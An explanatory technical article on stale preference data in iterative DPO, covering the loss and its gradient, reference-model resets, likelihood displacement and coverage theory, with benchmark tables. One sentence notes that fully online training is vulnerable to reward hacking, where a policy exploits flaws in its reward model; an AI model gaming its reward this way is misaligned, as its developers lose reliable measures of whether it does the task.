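# Stale preference data in iterative DPO, and buffers that keep only recent rounds

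## What is iterative DPO, and when is a preference pair stale?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The original version uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before training begins.

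Iterative DPO gathers new comparisons during training. In each round, the model generates responses, a judge ranks them, and the model trains on the rankings. The updated model then generates responses for the next round. From the second round on, developers also have comparisons between responses that an earlier version of the model wrote, and they have to decide whether to keep training on them.

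### From probabilities to the DPO loss

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, often hundreds of numbers below one. The product is tiny, so practitioners work with its natural logarithm. A response with a log-probability of −40 is about seven times as likely as one at −42. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Training shifts this distribution, and because the probabilities must add up to one, making some responses more likely makes others less likely.

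A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The mark may come from a person, from a language model acting as judge, or from a reward model, which is a model trained on earlier preferences to give each response a numerical score. Rafailov and colleagues connect marks to scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of a response, the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

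$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

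DPO depends on that last property. RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from a frozen starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of straying. The best policy under this trade-off has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

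$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only four log-probabilities per pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big]-\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

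Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with weights $\theta$. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. The implicit reward margin $m$ is how much further the policy has moved from the reference model towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one.

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response by 3, the margin becomes 5, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.47. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it would fall by the same amount if the log-probability of the chosen response had dropped by 1 and that of the rejected response by 6.

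With $\beta=0.01$, reaching the same loss would require a margin of 50, so a small $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. They say RLHF keeps the policy close to the reference model so that it stays near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and its responses remain varied.

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model anchors the loss and also generates the responses in the dataset. If the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, the recipe first trains a reference model to imitate the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between the two. In iterative DPO, the model that generates the responses changes from round to round, and the model that anchors the loss may or may not change with it.

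### One round, with one prompt

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes the usual procedure for iterative DPO. Developers first fit a reward model to existing preference data. In each round, the current policy generates $K$ responses to every prompt, and the reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt form a preference pair, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

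Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the policy generates $K = 4$ responses. The reward model scores a clear account of how air scatters light (2.1), a correct but rambling answer (1.2), a vague one (0.3), and one claiming that the sky reflects the sea (−0.4). The scattering answer becomes the chosen response and the sea answer the rejected one, while the other two are not used. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap of 2.5 corresponds to a 92% chance that the judge prefers the scattering answer. After training on this pair and thousands like it, the policy gives the scattering answer more often and the sea answer less, and the next round begins with fresh samples. These usually answer new prompts, because each of the $T$ rounds tends to use its own $1/T$ share of the prompt set, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

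The judge can be a reward model, a language model, or the policy itself under a special prompt, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). For mathematics, a program can check the final answer. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped any prompt for which the policy's answers were all correct or all incorrect.

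### How often the generating model is refreshed

Offline and iterative DPO can both be described by one parameter, which Lanchantin and colleagues call the synchronisation interval, $s$. It is the number of training steps between two refreshes of the model that generates responses.

| Regime | Steps between refreshes ($s$) | Which model generates the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | infinite | a model that never changes during training |
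| Iterative DPO | a whole round | the policy as it stood when the round began |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 to 100 in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues | the policy as it stood at the last refresh |
| Fully online DPO | 1 | the current policy |

The line between iterative and online DPO is not sharp. According to the 2024 survey, iterative DPO with a single preference example per round is essentially online DPO, apart from the choice of reference model. Rounds also have no standard length. In the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, one pass over the prompts took 32 steps, while one pass over their roughly 257,000 maths problems, in batches of 64, would take about 4,000. They also compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds the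 group's average.

Developers who refresh the data once per round can generate all of that round's responses in parallel, which is much more efficient than refreshing at every step. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that fully online training is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit flaws in the reward model, and treats the iterative scheme as a compromise.

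A preference pair is on-policy if its responses came from the policy now in training, and off-policy if they came from anywhere else, such as people, another model or an earlier version of the policy. A pair is stale if its responses came from an earlier version of the same policy, and its age is the number of rounds since then. Every update changes the policy a little, so strictly only the first batch after a refresh is on-policy, but counting age in rounds ignores changes within a round.

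Reinforcement-learning papers measure staleness in smaller units. *Li²SAO* (2026) counts policy versions, and classes a token as off-policy only when the policy that generated it is more than one version behind. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) counts how many updates reuse the same set of responses, and tests 4, 8 and 16. Even the stalest data in that range would be fresher than most of the data a policy trains on in one long round of iterative DPO, so findings about staleness in one literature can't be applied to the other without converting the units.

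### What ages

Preference pairs become stale as training changes the policy and its own responses stop resembling those in the pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of standard DPO, because the loss is still computed on a distribution that is no longer relevant.

The label on such a pair can stay correct, since the scattering answer will always be better than the sea answer. But by the third round the policy may almost never mention the sea. Training on the pair then lowers the probability of a response that is already rare. This may still keep the policy from returning to the sea answer, but it doesn't train the policy to favor the better of two competent explanations, which are what it now produces. An old label is wrong only if it was wrong from the start or if the standard of judgement has changed since, as can happen when the policy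 acts as its own judge.

If the reward model isn't retrained, its labels for old responses stay as accurate as before, but its labels for new responses may get worse as those responses become less like its training data. A fresh pair can therefore have a worse label than a stale one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that when the reward model cannot represent people's true preferences exactly, RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data like the reward model's original training data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes this shift in responses as a common problem and reports faster training from a reward model that adapts to the policy's current responses.

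The severity of this problem depends on the kind of reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared separately trained reward models with the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy, which scores a response by $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Both were about equally accurate on familiar data. Both got worse on unfamiliar data, but the implicit reward got worse by more, with a mean drop in accuracy of 3% and a maximum of 7% across five settings. One test used responses from a Llama 3 model that had been through iterative DPO, which are close to what a reward model has to score in later rounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute a substantial part of iterative DPO's lead over offline DPO to the separate preference model, which would mean that fresh responses don't explain all of that lead.

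Prompts can also become stale. A maths problem that the policy now solves every time yields no pair under the rule of Lanchantin and colleagues. But changing the prompts carries a risk, because the reward model may not have been trained on similar ones. Lin and colleagues found lower accuracy when they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles.

The age of the reference model is independent of the age of the data. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) keeps the original checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) as the reference, whereas *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* replaces the reference with the latest policy in every round. When the reference becomes a copy of the policy, the margin on every pair returns to 0, even for pairs that the policy learned two rounds ago, while a fixed reference lets those pairs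 keep the margin they have gained.

Lanchantin and colleagues provide good evidence that the age of the preference pairs and the age of the reference model are separate issues. In fully online DPO on maths, where the responses were as fresh as possible, leaving the reference model at its starting point caused response length to collapse, and reward on held-out problems also fell. In their chat experiments they never updated the reference model, and training worked. An old reference model can therefore do harm even when no pairs are stale, though whether it does seems to depend on the task.

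### How studies measure the result

The usual metric is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed opponent's. AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. A model that matches the opponent scores 50%.

Judges of this kind tend to rate longer answers higher. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be verbose. The paper's length-controlled win rate uses a regression to separate the effect of length from the effects of the model and the instruction, then predicts the result for answers of equal length. This narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. The length-controlled score can still be gamed somewhat, since *Following Length Constraints in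 Instructions* (2024) raised one model's score from 23% to 29% through length instructions alone.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from 500 difficult user prompts. It also uses a language model as a judge to compare the model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, to cancel any preference for whichever comes first.

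Small differences on these benchmarks may not be real. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and reported length-controlled win rates of 10.09% after ordinary DPO, 13.56% after one round with a separate reward model, and 13.86% after a second. Lanchantin and colleagues report standard errors of 1.0 to 1.5 points for their own scores on the same benchmark. By that measure, the first round's gain is probably real, but the second round's 0.3-point gain could easily be noise.

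## Why does a pair from an earlier policy teach the current one less?

A preference pair affects the policy only through the gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction and size of each change to the model's weights. A stale pair's gradient can be small because the policy has already learnt the comparison. It can also be large but mostly wasted, because it changes the probabilities of responses that the policy no longer generates. Which of these happens depends largely on the reference model.

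### The gradient of the loss

For a single pair the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model stays frozen during training, so its log-probabilities contribute nothing to the bracket. They still enter the margin $m$, and so affect the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which weights the pair. Each training step moves against the gradient, pushing the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down, and the weight scales both changes.

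The weight is the probability that the judge would prefer the rejected response if the policy's implicit reward were accurate. It is close to 1 for a pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round, 0.5 for a pair it hasn't learnt, and close to 0 for a pair it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

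The formula doesn't weight a pair by how often the current policy would write either response. Lanchantin and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets developers train on responses from any model. The drawback is that a pair doesn't lose influence just because the current policy no longer writes responses like those in it.

### One old pair, two reference models

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the policy learnt a pair in round 1, and its margin on that pair, measured relative to the original model, is now 30.

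If the original model is still the reference, the weight is $\sigma(-3)$, or about 0.047. An unlearnt pair has a weight of 0.5, more than ten times as much. In a batch of 128 pairs, half of them old pairs like this one and half unlearnt, the weights add up to about 35, so the batch contributes roughly as much as 70 unlearnt pairs would but takes as much compute as any other batch of 128. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so the update may not shrink by this much, but the unlearnt pairs will mostly determine its direction.

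How quickly an old pair loses its influence on training depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, a margin of 30 leaves the weight at 0.43, so the pair still affects training nearly as much as a new one. With $\beta=0.5$, the weight at the same margin is about $3\times10^{-7}$.

A low weight doesn't always mean the pair is useless. A margin of 30 at $\beta=0.1$ corresponds to a reward gap of 3, at which the judge prefers the better response about 95% of the time. Among 100 such comparisons, about five will have the opposite label, each with a weight of 0.95. Their combined effect on the margin roughly cancels that of the other 95, which keeps the margin where it should be. But a reward model that always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen produces no opposing labels, so further passes over its pairs keep widening the margin, though more and more slowly.

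Now suppose the developers replace the reference with a copy of the current policy. The margin returns to 0 and the weight to 0.5, although the policy itself hasn't changed. Training on the old pair until its margin reaches 30 again raises the margin relative to the original model to 60. At that margin, the implicit reward gives the chosen response a 99.75% chance of being preferred, although it is actually preferred 95% of the time.

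### Repeated resets compound

The same thing happens to the whole policy. Suppose each round solves its objective exactly, with the same reward $r$ and the same $\beta$. Starting from the original model $\pi_0$, the first round gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$. If $\pi_1$ then becomes the reference, the second round multiplies by the same factor again, giving $\pi_2\propto\pi_0\exp(2r/\beta)$. After $T$ rounds,

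$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(T\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, $T$ ideal rounds produce the same policy as a single round with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$. If the reference stays fixed at $\pi_0$, every ideal round has the same solution, $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$ up to normalisation.

Small differences in reward grow quickly under this rule. For example, the original model might write two competent explanations equally often, with rewards that differ by 0.1. The judge prefers the better one only 52.5% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy writes the better one 2.7 times as often as the other after one round, 20 times as often after three, and about 22,000 times as often after ten.

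In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) derive this formula and point out that the policy eventually puts all its probability on the highest-reward response. Average reward keeps rising, but the policy loses the variety that the original objective would have preserved. They advise keeping the original model as the reference in on-policy DPO.

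The experiments used REBEL, a method related to DPO. It fits the policy's log-probability ratios to differences in reward and uses the previous round's policy as its reference. REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.8% in round 1 to 43.8% in round 3, then fell to 42.9% by round 5. A variant that subtracts the reward already learnt in earlier rounds kept improving, from 39.0% to 44.1%.

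This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The decline of 0.9 points is smaller than the standard errors Lanchantin and colleagues report on the same benchmark. The REBEL runs also began with the coefficient that corresponds to $\beta$ set to one millionth. At that value, the ideal solution puts nearly all its probability on the best response in the first round, so real training must have stopped far short of it.

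Resetting the reference can also help. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) split their preference data into three parts, trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model on one part at a time, and updated the reference between parts. The model scored 61.01 on their in-house benchmark, compared with 59.27 for a single stage of DPO. They used each part in only one stage, so they never reused a pair after a reset. In the maths experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, the fixed reference caused the damage.

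Compounding also occurs when a policy trains only on fresh pairs, if its reference moves every round and the reward stays the same. Old pairs make the problem more specific because they repeat the push on comparisons that the policy has already learnt. I would therefore worry most about accumulating old pairs while also resetting the reference each round.

### Old responses become improbable

Suppose the original model wrote a 200-token response, and later training has lowered its log-probability by an average of 0.05 per token. Each token is still about 95% as likely as before, but the log-probability of the whole response has fallen by 10, which makes it $e^{-10}$, or about 1/22,000, times as likely. If the original model wrote it once in a thousand samples, the current policy writes it about once in 22 million.

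As the policy changes, both responses in a pair can lose the same amount of log-probability, which leaves the margin and the pair's weight unchanged. DPO may then give half the maximum weight to two responses that the policy will almost never write. The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies a pair's influence by the ratio of its responses' probability under the current policy to their probability under the policy that wrote them.

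*P²-DPO* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the sigmoid weight removes the gradient altogether for strictly off-policy pairs. That can't be true at the first step, when the policy equals the reference and every pair has a weight of 0.5, however improbable its responses are, but it can become true soon afterwards. If a chosen response's log-probability rises from −300 to −270 while the rejected one's doesn't change, the margin reaches 30 and the weight falls to 0.047, yet the policy still never writes the chosen response. *P²-DPO* also counts a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it a non-trivial probability. By that definition, a round-1 pair stays on-policy for as long as the original model is the reference, even after the policy has moved away from that model.

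Training on text that the policy no longer writes can change its behaviour only by generalisation. Ren and Sutherland (2024) worked out how this happens in a single step, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out their result. After a step on response $y$ to prompt $x$, the log-probabilities for another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

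Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the logits for the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. For a language model, the input includes both the prompt and the text written so far.

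If $\mathcal{K}$ is close to zero, a step on the old response barely affects the new one. Even if $\mathcal{K}$ is large, the old pair may not be useful, because the step could raise the log-probabilities of two competent explanations by the same amount.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that, according to Ren and Sutherland, the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If so, an old pair still affects any given text about as much as before, but it teaches the policy less because the policy now writes different text.

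The best early evidence on how well what DPO learns transfers to new data is a 2024 comparison by Lin and colleagues, which found that DPO's implicit reward handled unfamiliar data worse than separately trained reward models did. The separate models outperformed it in 52% of experiments on familiar data and in more than 90% on unfamiliar data.

The weakness also affected training. When Lin and colleagues used the implicit reward to label new pairs for iterative DPO, the two-billion-parameter policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 11.13% after two rounds, compared with 13.86% when a separate reward model labeled the pairs. Still, the implicit reward lost only 3% in accuracy on average on unfamiliar data, so old comparisons probably teach something about new responses. That data came from other datasets and other models, not from later versions of the policy being tested.

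In a later test, Yu and colleagues trained a larger, 30-billion-parameter policy on preference pairs gathered for a different model family. Standard DPO converged slowly, which they attribute to the mismatch between the reference model and the data. When they first fine-tuned the policy on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference, training was more stable and ended with a lower loss and more accurate rankings.

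This result applies most directly to stale pairs under a reset reference. With a fixed reference, round-1 pairs match the reference, since it generated them, but they don't match the current policy. In this comparison, Yu and colleagues measured loss and ranking accuracy, which don't show how good the model's own responses became.

### Where the probability goes

Lowering the probability of a rejected response must raise the probability of some other response, which may not be the chosen one. At a single position in the text, lowering one token's log-probability reduces its own logit and raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of those other tokens gains the most.

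Suppose the model gives 90% to its favourite token, 9% to the chosen one and 1% to the rejected one. One step of size 1 against the rejected token alone has this effect:

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 90% | +0.90 | 95.6% |
| Chosen | 9% | +0.09 | 4.3% |
| Rejected | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The rejected token had little probability to lose, and the chosen token lost far more. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. A full DPO step also pushes the chosen token up. If the model could adjust each logit at this position independently, the two pushes together would leave the most likely token's logit unchanged, and the chosen token would gain probability. In longer responses, the pushes no longer cancel once the responses diverge, because they then act after different preceding text. They also affect the rest of the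 model's behaviour through shared weights.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", which the policy already ranks well below the chosen response. The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient from the rejected response can still be disproportionately large. Before weighting, a rejected token with 1% probability gets a downward push of 0.99 on its logit, while a chosen token with 95% probability gets an upward push of only 0.05. The DPO weight multiplies both pushes by the same factor, so they get smaller but their ratio stays the same.

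In many stale pairs, the rejected response is already improbable under the current policy. Pushing it down further can cause squeezing, where probability moves to the policy's most likely outputs instead of the chosen response. With a fixed reference, a pair the policy has already learnt has a low weight in the DPO gradient, which limits this damage. Resetting the reference to the current policy restores the weight to 0.5 while the rejected response stays improbable, so old pairs may then cause more squeezing. This is an inference from the gradient, and none of these studies directly compared squeezing on old and fresh pairs.

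Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied the broader phenomenon, which they call likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports that training can make the preferred answer less likely, even with one prompt and one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell by as much as 84 points, from 85% to 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose. The paper's explanation is that training moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors it uses to score "No" and "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other largely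 cancels what the two words share, including much of their negative meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they defined the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

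$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. Yu and colleagues later found that a similar term made results worse in most of their task domains, though it helped with counting.

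By the CHES measure, an old pair could be safer than a fresh one. Similarity matters in both the on-policy and off-policy pairs that Razin and colleagues cover. Two fresh responses from a well-trained policy may resemble each other closely, while the responses in an old pair, such as the scattering and sea answers, differ obviously. Harmful pushes also occur in on-policy training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO, where the responses are new in every iteration, and proposes a score to identify harmful tokens before an update.

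*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the updates against rejected responses, which make errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply. To reduce squeezing, it uses an existing training method that steers the model towards flatter regions of the loss. This method leaves the data unchanged, which suggests that dropping old pairs isn't the only way to reduce squeezing.

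A falling probability for the chosen response can even be a good sign. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose features are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. The policy starts with equal probability on each. Suppose the data contain only the second and third responses, and the judge prefers the second. Training then favours the first feature over the second, which helps the first response most, even though it isn't in the data. If the first response's logit rises by 2 and the third's falls by 2, the first ends up with 87% of the probability, while the chosen response falls from 33% to 12%. If the first response is the best, the policy has extrapolated correctly from the pair. An old pair can help a newer policy in the same way.

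### How much one comparison reveals

A comparison also gives less information about the reward gap between two responses when the judge almost always prefers the same one. If the judge prefers one response with probability $p$, a single label carries $p(1-p)$ units of Fisher information about the gap. That is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0475 at 95 to 5, so it takes about five lopsided comparisons to match one close one. With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.2 at even odds and 0.46 at 95 to 5.

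The judge determines the probability $p$, which doesn't change as the pair ages. But early policies make more gross errors, so their pairs are more likely to contain one clearly better response, whereas a later policy tends to produce responses closer in quality.

Kim and colleagues include this effect in their proofs through the curvature of the Bradley-Terry model, and consider it mild compared with the effect of how well the data cover the target policy. The formula also assumes that labels are drawn at random according to the judge's preference probabilities. A reward model that always picks the higher-scoring response doesn't label at random, and developers who can see its scores can read the size of the gap directly.

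Close comparisons aren't always the better training data. Yu and colleagues compared three ways of selecting pairs, all of which required a minimum gap in score. Choosing the widest gaps gave an average of 61.01 on their benchmark, choosing at random gave 60.76, and choosing the narrowest gaps gave 59.96. The differences are small and come without error bars, but they weigh against preferring near-ties. A wide gap makes the label more likely to be right, which may matter more when the judge is imperfect.

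### What coverage theory proves

Coverage describes how well a dataset represents the responses that a policy might write. Song and colleagues define global coverage as the requirement that, for every policy $\pi$ under consideration,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

The data are assumed to come from the reference model, so the ratio compares how often a policy writes a response with how often the data would contain it. If the bound holds, the DPO policy falls short of the best policy by at most a multiple of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of its implicit reward on the data. If the bound does not hold, a policy can fit the data well and still be arbitrarily bad.

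The proof uses three responses, of which the reference model writes only two. Suppose the implicit reward is too low by just 0.01 on both of them, and $\beta=0.1$. The policy then gives the two a combined probability of $e^{-0.1}$, about 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to a response that no comparison has included. The penalty for departing from the reference becomes infinite, but the DPO loss doesn't reflect this because it measures the policy only on responses in the data.

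Online reinforcement learning needs less coverage from its data because it samples from the current policy and penalises departures from the reference on those samples. The data only have to cover policies within a limited distance of the reference. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, applies this idea by training on old preference pairs and adding a penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and brought the policy closer to the reference. Some of the weakness of offline DPO therefore comes from drift that the pairs don't constrain, and developers can reduce that drift without labelling new pairs.

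The theorem applies to stale pairs only indirectly. It concerns a fixed dataset, and Song and colleagues leave methods that combine offline data with online labels to future work. It shows that a bad policy is compatible with the data, but does not show that training will find one. A language model also gives every response nonzero probability, so the ratio is never infinite, but it can still be too large for the guarantee to be useful. For example, if a 200-token response has gained 0.05 in log-probability per token since the data were collected, the ratio is 22,000.

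The theorem gives developers a reason to add fresh pairs, but not to discard old ones. If half the pairs in a buffer come from the current policy, the ratio for that policy can't exceed 2, whatever the other half contains. Old pairs take up room in the batch, but they don't undo the coverage that fresh ones provide.

Kim and colleagues extend the theory to repeated rounds, showing that each sufficiently large batch of fresh pairs brings the policy closer to the target, which improves the coverage of the next batch. In the worst case, a learner with data only from the original model needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the policy's parameters, where $C$ measures how poorly that model covers the target. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ bounds the distance to the target. With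 $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, the first learner needs about 100,000 comparisons and on-policy DPO needs about 3,900.

The proof assumes a simplified class of policies and a judge whose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, on-policy data also did better, with a length-controlled win rate of 45.4% after three rounds, compared with 41.3% after three passes over off-policy data. But the proof and the experiment compare fresh data with old data alone, not with a buffer that mixes the two.

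In the same paper, Kim and colleagues also show that fixed data can remain useful. Their sampler takes half its responses from the current policy and half from a distribution chosen before training to cover the possible differences between responses evenly. In their simplified setting, it needs only two rounds, and its guarantee no longer depends on how well the original model covers the target. The fixed half never adapts to the policy, so its value comes entirely from its broad coverage. Pairs left over from earlier rounds were not chosen for coverage, so they may or may not provide it.

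## How much performance does stale data cost?

A policy trained throughout on responses from its original model can lose half or more of the improvement that DPO would otherwise bring. In the most direct experiments, refreshing the responses every 10 steps, or every 100 for mathematics, recovered nearly all of that loss. Few experiments cover the range between these extremes, which includes buffers that hold two or three old rounds.

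### Refreshing the responses more or less often

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most complete test, varying the synchronisation interval $s$ from 1 to infinity on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, they trained on problems with checkable answers from NuminaMath, a public collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three test sets, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
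|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO ($s=\infty$) | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=100$) | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=10$) | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO ($s=1$) | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on Math500 and 44% on NuminaMath. Changing the interval between updates of the generating model from 1 to 100 steps made no consistent difference. A hundred steps is a long lag here, since the policy trains on 6,400 problems in that time, at 64 per batch. The standard errors on AMC23 are too large to separate the methods. All the standard errors come from sampling 50 solutions to each problem, so they don't include variation between training runs.

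For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and scored the responses with an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Two judges, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o, compared the trained models with the benchmarks' fixed baseline models. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
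|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO ($s=\infty$) | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=10$) | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=5$) | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO ($s=1$) | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

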